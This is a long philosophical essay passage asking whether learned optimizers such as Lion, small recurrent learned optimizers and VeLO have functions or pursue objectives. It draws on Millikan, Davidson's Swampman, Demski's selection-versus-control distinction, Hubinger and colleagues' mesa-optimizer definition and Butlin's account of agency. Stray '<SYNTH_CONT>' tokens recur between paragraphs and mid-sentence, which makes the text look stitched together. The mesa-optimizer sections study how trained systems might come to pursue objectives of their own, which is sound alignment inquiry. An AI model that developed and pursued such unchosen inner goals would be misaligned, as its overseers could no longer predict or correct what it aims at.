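The best case for saying that Lion has a function comes from the competition between programs that produced it. Programs that trained better models left more descendants, and the features that made the difference are still in the code. Chen and colleagues tested one of these features by replacing Lion's two averaging constants with a single one. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, this cut a small image model's accuracy from 79.5 per cent to about 78.2, and a larger model's from 80.8 to between 79.5 and 79.9. These tests came after the search, so they don't prove that the feature also mattered during it, but that is the natural explanation.

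If this is right, Lion's effect on trained models is part of what caused it to exist and to have the form it does. Lion then has a function on grounds as good as those for bottle caps and pumps. Its having a function also gives us a reason to call some of its results failures. For example, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abrupt jumps of the sign function can stop some models from converging. If we looked only at Lion's present dispositions, we could say that it trains some models and not others, but we would need some other standard to count the untrained models as failures.

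It is safer to say that Lion's function is to train models that do well on held-out data, which it usually does by lowering the training loss, than to say that its function is to lower the training loss. The search scored performance on held-out data, and in one comparison on ImageNet, Lion produced a model with a higher training error than AdamW's but about two percentage points more validation accuracy. Lowering the training loss could still be a function of Lion as a means to doing well on held-out data, just as pumping is a function of the heart as a means to circulating blood. But in that comparison, Lion did better on what the search rewarded despite doing worse at the supposed means.

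### From function to pursuit

Hearts have functions, but few people would say that a heart pursues the circulation of blood. Millikan argues that verbs such as "fleeing" and "stalking" classify behaviour by what it is for, whether or not it succeeds, and that history determines what it is for. By the same reasoning, Lion's steps could count as attempts to train a good model. But Millikan applies the same notion of function to hearts and to hunting. If having a function in this sense were enough for trying, hearts would be trying too, so something else must distinguish a hunting animal from its heart.

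Chen and colleagues chose Lion over other promising programs partly because it needs little memory. It stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which in one case halved the chips needed to train an image model from sixteen to eight. If human choice counts as selection, saving memory is one of Lion's functions. But nothing in the rule measures memory use or responds to it, so it would be strange to say that Lion pursues low memory use. Being selected for producing accurate models can't be enough to make Lion pursue accuracy either, unless we can point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

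Feedback is the obvious candidate, since Lion responds to gradients. In the one-parameter example, $w$ reaches the minimum at 3 after thirty steps, but Lion's running average still produces upward steps. So $w$ keeps rising for eighteen more steps, to 4.8, where the loss is 3.24, before it turns back. Overshooting doesn't show that a system has no goal, because heating systems and people also overshoot. That $w$ turns back might even be a reason to say that Lion, together with the loss, pursues a low inner loss.

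But this feedback is about the wrong quantity for the selection view. The search selected Lion for performance on held-out data, but Lion receives gradients of the training loss and no information about held-out performance. The largest image model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned with Lion overfitted, and its accuracy on one test set fell from 83.83 per cent at its best point to 83.54 at the end. The drop is small, but Lion would have continued in the same way after a large one, because none of its inputs measured held-out accuracy.

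Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for, from *The Nature of Selection* (1984), helps explain what the search could and couldn't have produced. He describes a toy that sorts balls through layers of holes. The smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but selection for being small, because size is what gets a ball through the holes. In the same way, there was selection of the useless cosine line in Lion's ancestor, which survived because it was in a good program. Near the end of five searches, about 70 per cent of the lines in the programs had no effect on the output.

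The search could have selected for pursuing accurate models only if some programs pursued them and scored better as a result. On the representation-and-search view, no program pursued them, because the programs received no validation scores and had no loops or conditional statements with which to compare possible updates. Chen and colleagues tried adding both kinds of statement in early experiments but dropped them because the results didn't improve. The search selected for training good models, which a fixed sequence of arithmetic could do.

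The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a similar point about animals in 1992, arguing that organisms are better understood as executing adaptations than as maximizing fitness. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, and people still have it in places where sugar mostly makes them ill. They act on the taste without working out what would leave them the most descendants. Lion likewise carries out arithmetic that scored well on small tasks, whether or not it suits the task at hand. When Chen and colleagues trained larger models with Lion, they had to choose a suitable step size and weight decay themselves.

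However, something that executes an adaptation can still have goals. Someone who crosses town for a cake is pursuing a cake, even though evolution selected the taste for sweet food for its effect on reproduction. This argument therefore counts against Lion pursuing the meta-objective, but it leaves open whether Lion pursues the inner loss and whether Butlin's proposal about selection over whole episodes is right.

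### The same lines typed by chance

Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment makes the dependence on history harder to accept. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by chance turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and greets his friends. Davidson thought that this "Swampman" wouldn't mean anything by its words, because it had never learned any. Many people find this hard to believe, and *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among those the example threatens.

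Suppose someone hits keys at random and happens to type the code for Lion. If we run this program and the original on the same model, with the same settings and the same data in the same order, they will make identical changes to every parameter at every step. But on the historical theories, only the original has the function of training good models, at least until someone notices the accidental program and starts copying it because it works. If having that function were the same as pursuing that objective, only the original would be pursuing it, and we couldn't tell which program that was by testing them as they ran.

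Millikan accepts this result for functions. She says that in an accidental double of a person, neither the heart nor scratching an itch has a proper function. In her view, a theory of function is like the theory that water is H₂O, because it describes what lies behind the signs we normally go by. Useful parts and purposive-looking behaviour are signs of purpose, just as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acid, but a freak case can show these signs without having a purpose. She adds that complicated things with such dispositions never in fact turn up without the right history.

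This last point is convincing for people but much weaker for update rules, which can be very simple. Anyone who types 0.1 as a step size duplicates a learned step size of 0.1. Rules with different histories also resemble each other in practice. Chen and colleagues report that their search found programs resembling AdaGrad, which people had designed years earlier. A separate evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), produced another rule with sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's terms.

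SignSGD is an even closer match. It was designed mainly to reduce the data that machines exchange when they train a model together. If we set Lion's two averaging constants to the same value and leave out weight decay, it becomes signSGD with momentum. A historical theory could then say that taking the sign is for saving communication in one program and for improving accuracy in the other, although both do exactly the same arithmetic.

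A selection theorist can accept all this and still argue that history matters. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same paper and ink as a real one, but it isn't money. Similarly, a stray error that changed a minus to a plus would be a malfunction in the original Lion but only a change in the accidental program, because no earlier program or designer had set a standard for the accidental one. History also explains why the original has two averaging constants instead of one, while the accidental program has two only by chance.

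These are good reasons to think that functions depend on history, but they don't show that pursuit does. We usually attribute goals to explain or predict what something will do, and in Dennett's intentional stance this is the whole basis for attributing them. If two programs have identical code, inputs and stored values, knowing where each came from doesn't help us predict what it will do. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues' search could give equivalent programs the same score without running them again, whatever their ancestry.

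The deflationary view seems right on this point. If pursuing an objective is supposed to show in behaviour, two identical copies of a rule must either both pursue it or both not, wherever they came from, because their origin doesn't change what the code does. The same applies to hand-written rules, since Adam would work the same way if an evolutionary search had found it. But both copies of Lion might pursue a low inner loss, or neither might. To decide which, we need to look at how a rule works and how it behaves in new situations.

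## What small recurrent optimizers compute, and whether they search

Lion is short enough that a reader can check every line and see that it does no search. A neural network with a memory is harder to read and could be doing something more sophisticated, so it is a better test of the representation-and-search view. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimizer of this kind in 2016, and a group at Google later worked out much of how similar ones operate.

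### One small network, copied for every parameter

The 2016 optimizer is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. It has two layers, each with 20 units of a common type called long short-term memory. At every inner step, the network uses its hidden state and the gradient for one parameter of the model to compute a change to that parameter and a new hidden state.

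The researchers ran a separate copy of the small network for each parameter. They wanted to train models with tens of thousands of parameters, and a single network that handled them all together would have needed an enormous hidden state. The copies all use the same $\phi$, but each has its own hidden state, so the same gradient can produce different changes in two parameters with different histories. No copy receives the loss, the current value of its parameter or any information from the other copies.

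Gradients in different layers of a model can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, and small variations in a neural network's inputs tend to have little effect on its output. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore give their learned optimizer two numbers for most gradients. The first is the natural logarithm of the gradient's size, divided by ten, and the second is the gradient's sign. A gradient of 0.001 becomes −0.69 and 1, and a gradient of −0.1 becomes −0.23 and −1.

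The outer loop was meant to lower the summed loss over runs of typically 100 steps, but it differentiated through only 20 steps at a time. Changing $\phi$ also changes the model's later parameters, and so the gradients that the network receives. To avoid computing second derivatives, the outer loop treated those gradients as fixed. This matters for Butlin's proposal about selection over whole episodes, because the rule's outputs did affect its later inputs, but the training signal omitted that influence.

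On a small MNIST classifier, the learned optimizer beat well-tuned hand-written rules over 100 steps and stayed ahead when the run continued to 200, but it failed when the researchers changed the classifier's activation function. To find out what the optimizer was doing, they tracked its updates to single colour values in a task where the parameters were the pixels of an image being restyled. The updates were larger than Adam's and showed a kind of momentum with a shorter memory. When they plotted the update against the gradient, the curve often looked like a step, as Adam's does, but at some points in the run the step went the opposite way from Adam's, which surprised them.

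### Reading the hidden state

Niru Maheswaranathan, David Sussillo and colleagues went much further in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Their optimizers were also recurrent networks whose only input was the gradient, and the meta-objective was the average training loss over a run of about 200 steps. They meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

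- linear regression problems, whose losses are bowl-shaped;
- the Rosenbrock function, $(1-x)^2+100(y-x^2)^2$, which has a curved valley with its lowest point at $x=y=1$;
- a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interlocking crescents of points;
- a network with 82,250 parameters that classifies MNIST digits, the only task with noisy gradients.

For comparison, they tried 2,500 settings each of momentum, RMSProp and Adam on every task. The learned optimizers had the best average meta-objective on all four tasks. On linear regression, momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had a better average because its loss was lower earlier.

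To see what an optimizer does at a given moment, the researchers held its hidden state constant and plotted the update against the gradient. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line, and the step size determines its slope. Momentum moves the line up or down, so the parameter changes even when the gradient is zero. RMSProp changes the slope, and clipping flattens the ends of the line.

To see how the hidden state itself changes, they looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the gradient does. Near a fixed point, the network's complicated arithmetic is almost linear and much easier to understand. A made-up optimizer with a single number $h$ as its memory is enough to show how this works:

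$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_t + g_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.1\,h_{t+1}$$

tanh hardly alters small numbers and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. When the gradient is zero, the only fixed point is $h=0$. Near it, the memory follows $h_{t+1} \approx 0.9\,h_t + g_t$, which is ordinary momentum. If $h$ starts at 0 and receives a single gradient of 0.01, it goes to about 0.01, then 0.009, then 0.0081, and the parameter keeps moving a little at each step.

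### Four familiar mechanisms

A real hidden state contains many numbers that affect one another. But in the linear approximation, a change of coordinates separates them, and each new coordinate $v_j$ follows its own equation:

$$v_j' = \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

This is momentum with several timescales. The $\beta_j$ are the eigenvalues of the linear approximation's matrix and determine how long each coordinate retains past gradients. A gradient's influence halves in about 7 steps at $\beta_j=0.9$ and about 69 steps at $\beta_j=0.99$.

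Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, on the first three tasks, the optimizers' hidden states settled at a single fixed point and only one or two coordinates mattered. The MNIST optimizer had a line of fixed points and seemed to use several timescales of momentum.

The simplest case was a linear regression optimizer that performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. One coordinate dominated the optimizer, and that coordinate's $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ matched the best momentum settings for these problems, which the researchers could derive mathematically. When they ran that coordinate alone, it behaved almost exactly like the whole network. With more meta-training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum.

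Clipping comes from the network's limited output range. In the one-number example, gradients of 5 and 50 both move the parameter by almost exactly 0.1. The regression optimizer mostly stayed in the range where its updates were proportional to the gradient, but the Rosenbrock optimizer more often operated where the update levels off. The researchers suggest that this let it take large steps along the valley and remain stable when a step landed on the steep ground outside. On MNIST, very large gradients produced smaller updates than moderate ones. This happened in several separately trained optimizers, and the researchers couldn't explain what benefit it had, if any.

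The optimizers also reduced their step sizes after a series of large gradients. If we hold the gradient at 0.5 in the one-number example, $h$ settles at about 0.85, where the update is only 58 per cent as sensitive to a small new gradient as it is at $h=0$. When the gradient returns to zero, $h$ drifts back to zero and the update regains its full sensitivity. In the real networks, each constant gradient had its own fixed point, and on the first three tasks these points formed an S-shaped curve. Large gradients pulled the hidden state towards the ends of the curve, where updates were less sensitive to new gradients. RMSProp achieves a similar effect by dividing each gradient by the typical size of recent ones.

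The smallest step sizes along this curve were close to the best constant step size for momentum. The researchers attribute this to momentum always needing a step size that is safe for the occasional large gradient, while the learned optimizers can take larger steps when gradients are small.

A step-size schedule needs another piece of memory. Suppose the one-number example had a second number that started at 1, shrank slightly at every step, and multiplied each gradient before it reached $h$. The step size would then fall over time regardless of the gradients. To look for such a schedule, the researchers fed their optimizers zero gradients and watched the hidden state move from its starting point to the fixed point. In the regression and MNIST optimizers, the effective step size rose and then fell while the hidden state moved. The parameters didn't change, because the hidden state moved only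 in directions that don't affect the output.

The MNIST optimizer also used larger step sizes in later layers of the model. It received no information about which layer a parameter was in, but gradient sizes differed between layers and could have indicated the layer. The researchers stress that this finding is only a correlation, and say they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms fit together.

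Later work often makes part of the mechanism explicit. Moudgil and colleagues rescale the output of their learned network to a standard size at each step, and they report that training then behaves much as it does under AdamW. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, a 2026 paper of that name, avoids networks with hidden mechanisms and searches for rules of the form

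$$\Delta w = \lambda\, b\big(u_1(o_1),\, u_2(o_2)\big)$$

Here $o_1$ and $o_2$ are quantities taken from standard update rules, $u_1$ and $u_2$ transform them, $b$ combines the results, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. A reader can see from the formula, without reverse-engineering, that such a rule does not compare possible updates.

### Does the network search?

The recurrent networks don't seem to have the options, the internal objective or the search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

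To search, a network would have to evaluate more than one possible update. But momentum, clipping, adaptation and schedules are all ways of computing a single update from a gradient and a memory. In the optimizer that imitated momentum, one coordinate accounted for almost all of the behaviour, which leaves little for a search to explain. The evidence is weaker for the better optimizers because the linear approximation holds only near fixed points. Still, any search would have to happen in one pass through a small network that receives only one gradient.

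Choosing between updates also requires some estimate of how good each one would be. A gradient alone doesn't provide this estimate, but a rule with memory could in principle work it out. On the loss $(w-3)^2$, for example, the gradient is −6 at $w=0$ and −4.8 at $w=0.6$. It has risen by 1.2 over a distance of 0.6, or 2 per unit, so it will reach zero after another 2.4 units, at $w=3$. A rule that remembered its last step and the last gradient could make this calculation and jump straight to the minimum, and it would then represent the shape of the loss.

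BFGS does something similar for many parameters at once. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed a version of their optimizer in which the copies share a memory and could, in theory, simulate BFGS. But the reverse-engineered networks had no shared memory, and the researchers who studied them did not report finding anything like this calculation. As the example shows, a series of gradients carries information about curvature, although *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) argues that learned optimizers can't easily represent methods that use curvature because they receive only gradients. The more serious obstacle is that each copy receives the gradient for only one parameter, and that gradient also changes when the other parameters move.

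A system can use a formula that a planner would choose without planning anything itself. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) derives the update rules that would be optimal under various assumptions, including that a learner plans a whole sequence of updates instead of only the next one. In this framework, rules like Adam are ways of using an inferred shape of the loss. This helps explain why such rules work, and it could be used to argue that the familiar mechanisms contain an implicit model of the loss. But the theorist who derived the formula did the planning, much as the outer loop did for a learned rule.

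Hubinger and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this result. A training process can put its effort into tuning fixed responses or into building a system that searches for itself. Let $P$ be the total effort available to the training process, $x$ the amount of optimization that the trained system performs on each problem, and $f(x)$ the effort needed to build such a system. If there are $N$ problems, each needing a completely different solution, the best $x$ is

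$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

An extra unit of optimization by the trained system is therefore worthwhile only while it takes fewer than $N$ units from the training process. Each reverse-engineered optimizer was trained on a single narrow family of tasks, so $N$ was small, and the outer loop could tune the optimizer's responses over 160,000 complete runs. The paper calls this a toy model, but the model suggests that rules trained on very varied tasks would be more likely to search.

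### Where the system ends

Hubinger and colleagues set learned update rules aside because optimizing is their assigned task. They are concerned with models that are given another task, such as solving mazes, and come to search because searching helps with it. Nobody chose the objective of that search, whereas the user of an update rule supplies its loss.

Yet the same paper cites the 2016 optimizer as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Whether it is good evidence depends on what we count as part of the system. The frozen rule alone does not seem to meet the definition. But if we include the model, the loss and the code that computes the gradients, the system has an explicit objective, written in the code for the loss, and meets the definition as well as any ordinary learning algorithm does.

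It may seem unfair to judge the update rule without the loss. A chess program searches through moves and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Without that function, the rest of the program would have no objective either, but nobody takes this as proof that chess programs don't try to win. Similarly, an update rule might pursue an objective even if it doesn't contain its own loss.

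A chess program keeps the same evaluation function from game to game, while an update rule gets a new loss for each new task. The update rule is more like a search routine in a software library, which works with any evaluation function it is given. If we say that the rule has the general objective of lowering whatever loss its gradients come from, then plain gradient descent has the same objective, and neither rule represents it.

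Including the loss in the system solves the problem, but the objective then comes from the loss and would stay the same if we replaced the learned rule with Adam. This objective also differs from the meta-objective, because the larger system contains no average over a run or over tasks. If this system pursues anything, it pursues a low inner loss, just as it would with a hand-written rule. That supports the deflationary view, not the claim that the learned rule pursues what the outer loop selected it for.

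The same rule could also be part of a true mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns the whole process of planning, including the steps that improve a plan. (Some researchers think that transformers run a somewhat similar inner learning algorithm.) If the steps in such a network happened to match those of the 2016 optimizer, the rule would belong to a system with its own internal objective, even though its arithmetic hadn't changed. On the search view, then, having a goal depends on both the rule and what it is connected to.

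### Control without search

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to the definition of a mesa-optimizer. He argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A selection process can try any of its options and gets a score for each, so only its final choice has to be good. A control process takes a single path and can't go back, so every decision matters. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to decide how to steer. The mesa-optimizer definition covers only selection.

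Demski thinks the search criterion excludes some fairly agent-like things. Plants achieve complicated results in complicated environments without any apparent search. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is and use a formula to calculate its course. It would represent its target but still have no goal by this criterion.

Search doesn't seem necessary for pursuing an objective. The rule that jumps to the minimum of $(w-3)^2$ calculates the best point without comparing options. A different rule might try twenty updates and keep the best. It would be odd to say that only the second rule pursues a low loss, when the first reaches it directly by making better use of the problem's structure. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, saying they assume search leads to coherent objectives but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for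 them.

Learned update rules fit a case Demski describes, in which a controller works inside a search. A clever search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses computation it can't get back. The controller's target is to quickly find whatever the search is looking for. This target is closer to the meta-objective than anything in the search view, because the summed loss over a run is low only if the loss falls quickly.

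If control is enough for pursuit, though, thermostats pursue temperatures and gradient descent pursues a low loss. Demski can exclude bottle caps, which have no real sensors or means of acting. He thinks things become agent-like somewhere between a thermostat and a chess program, but he doesn't say where. A defender of the deflationary view could accept this, since hand-written and learned rules would both count as pursuing objectives.

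A controller's target is also hard to identify. Demski notes that a controller need not represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer one, and that there may be no single correct objective to measure it against. The recurrent optimizers respond to gradients rather than losses. If the gradient stays at zero, the hidden state settles and the parameter stops moving. This happens at a minimum, but would also happen in a flat region where the loss was high. One could therefore say that the rule controls the gradient and that a low loss is the usual result.

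The best argument for insisting on search is that a system that compares options by an objective should go on choosing by that objective when its inputs change, while a controller tuned for familiar inputs may stop working. The 2016 optimizer failed with a different activation function, as we would expect of such a controller. But search doesn't guarantee success either, because, as Demski points out, a search inside a model of the world can do only as well as the model. We therefore need to test how robustly a system pursues its target, even if we know it searches.

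Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways to analyze a system rather than two kinds of system. For example, we can study how a chess program compares moves internally or how well it plays against an opponent. When we look inside the recurrent optimizers, we find no comparison of updates, but they do respond to feedback and usually lower the loss. That seems enough to say that such a rule, together with a loss, pursues a low inner loss in the modest sense that a thermostat pursues a temperature.

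It is much less clear that the rule pursues the meta-objective, a low average loss over the whole run. The learned schedules are the most promising evidence, because a good schedule depends on how long the run will last, but these networks receive no information about that length. Stopping the run after 100 steps instead of 200 would not change the first 100 updates. The schedule suits the length that the outer loop used, and the rule can't adjust it to any other. Such a schedule can lower the average loss even if the rule isn't pursuing that objective.

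## VeLO: accepting higher loss now for lower loss at the end

VeLO, a learned optimizer from Google, is much larger than the small recurrent optimizers and, unlike them, receives the planned number of steps as an input. When VeLO trains a model, the loss may stay level or rise for part of the run, then fall sharply just before the planned end. If a person worked like this, we would say they were accepting poor results now to get a good one later. This makes VeLO a better candidate than Lion or the recurrent optimizers for a frozen rule that pursues its meta-objective.

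### How VeLO computes an update

A model's parameters are grouped into arrays called tensors. The connections between two layers, for example, usually form one tensor. For each tensor, VeLO runs a copy of a recurrent network with 512 units, of the same general type as the 2016 optimizer. This network sets the weights of a second, tiny network, which has two layers of four units and computes the update for each parameter in the tensor separately.

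At each inner step, the recurrent network receives a summary of the tensor and of the run so far. As Metz and colleagues describe it, the summary includes:

- the mean and variance of the tensor's parameters;
- statistics of its past gradients, averaged over several time spans;
- whether the training loss has been falling, flat or rising over various time spans;
- the fraction of the run that is complete.

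A small network first mixes these summaries, so that each copy of the recurrent network also gets some information about the other tensors. Each copy then produces a number $c$ and a set of mixing weights. The mixing weights blend a stock of tiny networks, all of them products of meta-training, into a single one for this tensor. For each parameter, the blended network turns that parameter's own statistics into a number $d$, and the parameter changes by

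$$\Delta = 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001c}\,\lVert p\rVert$$

where $\lVert p\rVert$ is the overall size of the tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters).

This design takes little compute because the larger network runs only once per tensor, while the network that runs for each parameter, of which there may be millions, is tiny. Metz and colleagues compare it to earlier controllers, which are networks that adjust settings such as Adam's step size during training. VeLO's recurrent network is similar, but it adjusts the weights of another network.

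The fraction of the run enters as nine numbers of the form

$$\tanh\big(10\,(t/T-s)\big)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the planned number of steps, and $s$ takes nine values from 0.03 to 1.1. With $s=0.9$, the number is −0.76 when 80 per cent of the run is complete, 0 at 90 per cent, and 0.76 at the end. It takes the same values at the same fractions of a run of 1,000 steps and a run of 10,000. The user supplies $T$, which is the only setting that VeLO needs.

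### Meta-training on complete runs

VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run. The outer loop used evolution strategies, with each altered rule training a model from random initial parameters to the planned end of the run. Metz and colleagues accepted the extra computation of complete runs partly because they make it easy to measure the final loss. They report that optimizing the final loss led to lower final losses than optimizing the average loss over the run, as most earlier work had done.

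The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, language models, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and other learned optimizers, all with randomly chosen sizes and data. Planned run lengths ranged from 200 to 20,000 steps, and later up to 200,000. Because the lengths varied, the fraction of a run completed gave the optimizer information that a step count alone did not. Meta-training took about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips, or roughly 4,000 chip-months.

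Both the final loss and the researchers' decisions shaped VeLO. Metz and colleagues monitored its performance on a separate set of tasks and adjusted the meta-training in response. They moved to larger tasks when they saw signs of overfitting, returned to an earlier version when some evaluation tasks began to diverge, and lengthened the runs when VeLO did badly on long ones. They often judged VeLO by its tenth-percentile results, because they cared more about decent performance everywhere than about great speed on a few tasks.

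The VeLO paper also concedes that scaling each task's outer gradient to the same length left VeLO without a well-defined meta-objective. The scaling affects how meta-training traded one task against another, but it doesn't change the direction of any single task's gradient. We can therefore still say that meta-training favoured a low final training loss on each kind of task.

### A late drop in the loss

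In Metz and colleagues' own tests, a single run of VeLO beat Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 tasks in their main benchmark, though VeLO does much worse on models and runs far larger than those in its meta-training. They also ran VeLO on two image classifiers, with planned run lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. For both, the loss fell rapidly near the end of each run, so the drop came later in longer runs.

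The step sizes followed a schedule that nobody had programmed. On an image classifier and a small language model, they rose quickly, fell quickly, climbed slowly for much of the run, and fell again near the end. People often program a warmup and a final decay, but Metz and colleagues had never seen the slow climb. Step sizes also differed between tensors of the same model by up to six orders of magnitude, far more than with any hand-written rule they examined. The update formula can easily produce such differences because it multiplies three quantities. If each is a hundred times larger for one tensor than for another, the steps differ by a factor of a million.

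On some tasks where many optimizers reached a training loss near zero, VeLO seemed slow. Metz and colleagues explain that it has "no incentive" to reach a low loss early and therefore "waits until the very end". This is a natural way to describe the behaviour, but the lack of incentive weakens the comparison with a patient person. Someone who saves for a house gives up other things they would have enjoyed. By the standard of its score, VeLO sacrificed nothing when its loss was high in the middle of a run, because losses at that point had no weight.

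Another experiment shows that VeLO responds to the loss as well as to how far training has progressed. Metz and colleagues gave it the loss on held-out data in place of the training loss, but still computed the gradients from the training data. When the model began to overfit and the held-out loss rose, VeLO took smaller steps and the model overfitted less. This surprised the researchers, because held-out loss had played no part in meta-training.

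This could mean that VeLO pursues a low value of whatever loss it receives, but a much simpler habit of shrinking its steps when the loss input rises would have the same effect. During meta-training, a rising loss would often have meant that a run was becoming unstable, and smaller steps would have helped. A rule with this habit will shrink its steps whatever the input measures. Here the smaller steps happened to reduce overfitting, which people usually want, but they presumably slowed the fall in training loss, which meta-training had rewarded.

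### How a clock can produce the late drop

A very simple rule can behave this way. One example, applied to the earlier quadratic problem with curvature 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the shallow one, uses a step size of 1 for the first 80 per cent of the planned run, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For a run of 100 steps, this is the late-decay schedule. The table gives the expected loss for three planned lengths, leaving out the constant noise term as before.

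| Planned steps | Loss at 80 per cent of the run | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

After 100 steps, the loss is 0.12 if the planned length is 100 but 0.57 if it is 200. The losses differ only because the rule compares $t/T$ with 0.8. The rule contains no estimate of the later loss and cannot check whether the late drop happened. Someone who saw only the curves might mistake the higher loss in the longer run for a deliberate delay because more time was available.

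A step size that follows a clock can also make the loss rise. With a constant step size of 0.1, noise eventually holds the steep direction's contribution to the loss at about 0.026. Raising the step size to 1 increases that contribution to 0.5, but the shallow direction then improves about ten times faster. A slow increase in step size, like VeLO's, could therefore hold the total loss steady or raise it for a while and still lead to a lower loss after the final decay.

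VeLO could do all this in the same way, since numbers like the one with $s=0.9$ are well suited to shrinking the steps near the end. There is some evidence that it depends heavily on the clock. Metz and colleagues recorded the outputs of its recurrent network on about a hundred small tasks and plotted them so that similar outputs lay close together. Outputs from similar points in a run formed groups, as did outputs from similar tasks.

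None of this rules out that VeLO makes forecasts. A network with 512 units and a record of recent losses could in principle estimate where the loss is heading. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the hidden states of smaller optimizers, but Metz and colleagues published VeLO without a similar analysis and list it as future work. Still, VeLO's known behaviour gives us no reason to think it contains a forecast. The outer loop didn't need one either, because it ran every altered rule to the end and measured the loss there. Many trees drop their leaves as the days grow shorter, so they lose some sunlight but are protected in winter. They do this without forecasting winter, because their response to day length evolved over the many winters their ancestors went through.

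### Training an optimizer by reinforcement learning

If the late drop doesn't come from a forecast, the case for saying that VeLO has a goal must rest on how it acquired its habits. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions that change its situation, receives rewards or costs, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well in total. Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, pointed out that training a model fits this description. The situation, or state, consists of the model's current parameters together with the recent losses and gradients. An action is a change to the parameters, and the cost at each step is the loss there. The best policy is then the one with the lowest expected total cost,

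$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ell(\theta_t)\right]$$

which is the average-loss meta-objective except for a constant factor. VeLO's version has zero cost at every step but the last.

Li and Malik's learned optimizer was a network with a single layer of 50 units, trained on runs of 40 steps. On small classification problems that it had not trained on, it beat gradient descent, momentum and a more advanced hand-written method at almost every step. L-BFGS, another advanced method, ended with slightly lower losses than the learned optimizer. The learned optimizer also kept working on runs much longer than 40 steps.

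Their description also covers hand-written rules. They themselves call gradient descent a fixed policy that always moves against the gradient. If having a policy were enough for having a goal, gradient descent would have one. So anyone who thinks reinforcement learning gives learned rules goals has to show that the training produces a goal as well as a policy.

### Butlin's case for agency

Butlin offers an argument of this kind. He starts from Dretske's idea that agents learn to respond to features of their environment, but thinks it counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to respond to pictures of pandas by answering "panda", but it doesn't seem to be an agent. Its training supplied the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

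His contrasting example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, without being given the correct moves. A move might gain no points and still be needed to reach a part of the game where high scores were possible. DQN therefore estimated how much reward would eventually follow each move, and its training credited earlier moves for the points they led to.

Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and that its function is to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes. On his account, a system has goals if and only if it is an agent. AlexNet as a whole has no goal,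 although its parts have functions, as hearts do.

VeLO fits these conditions well. Each update changes the model, and so changes the gradients and losses that VeLO receives next. The episode is a complete training run, the feedback is the run's final loss, and nobody supplied correct updates. Large steps in the middle of a run can raise the loss at the time. Meta-training could favour them only because they made a lower final loss possible, which is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour.

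The 2016 optimizer is a less clear case because its training signal left out how its updates affected the gradients it received later. VeLO's evolution strategy included this effect because each altered rule trained a model and received the gradients that its own updates produced.

Li and Malik's optimizer is harder to classify, even though they were the ones who set out to use reinforcement learning. Their method, guided policy search, keeps two policies. Their follow-up, *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017), explains that the method improves a simple policy directly and then uses it to supply training examples for the neural network. At first, the examples came from momentum, tuned for each problem. Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it merely learned to copy a good agent through supervised learning. But guided policy search also keeps adjusting the simple policy to stay close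 to what the network does, so the process as a whole is sensitive to later losses. It is unclear whether that is enough to meet his criterion.

The names of the methods don't always match Butlin's terms. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* calls the training of the 2016 optimizer supervised learning, but supervised learning in Butlin's sense would supply the correct update for a given gradient, and that training never did.

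### Does the frozen rule still have the goal?

One could object that VeLO is not an agent because the version people download no longer learns from results. Butlin considers this objection for reinforcement learning in general, and says that a frozen system is still an agent because its outputs still result from a learning process of the right kind. An expert chess player who had lost the ability to learn would still be trying to win.

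But the chess player's present thoughts already give us a reason to say this, whereas Butlin's account relies on the history. Suppose someone trained a second network to reproduce VeLO's updates and succeeded perfectly. It would produce the same slow climb in step size and the same late drop in the loss. Butlin would say that only VeLO has the goal, because only VeLO's training was sensitive to the later effects of its updates. This is the same difficulty as with the two copies of Lion, but it is harder to dismiss as an unusual case, because researchers often train one network to copy another.

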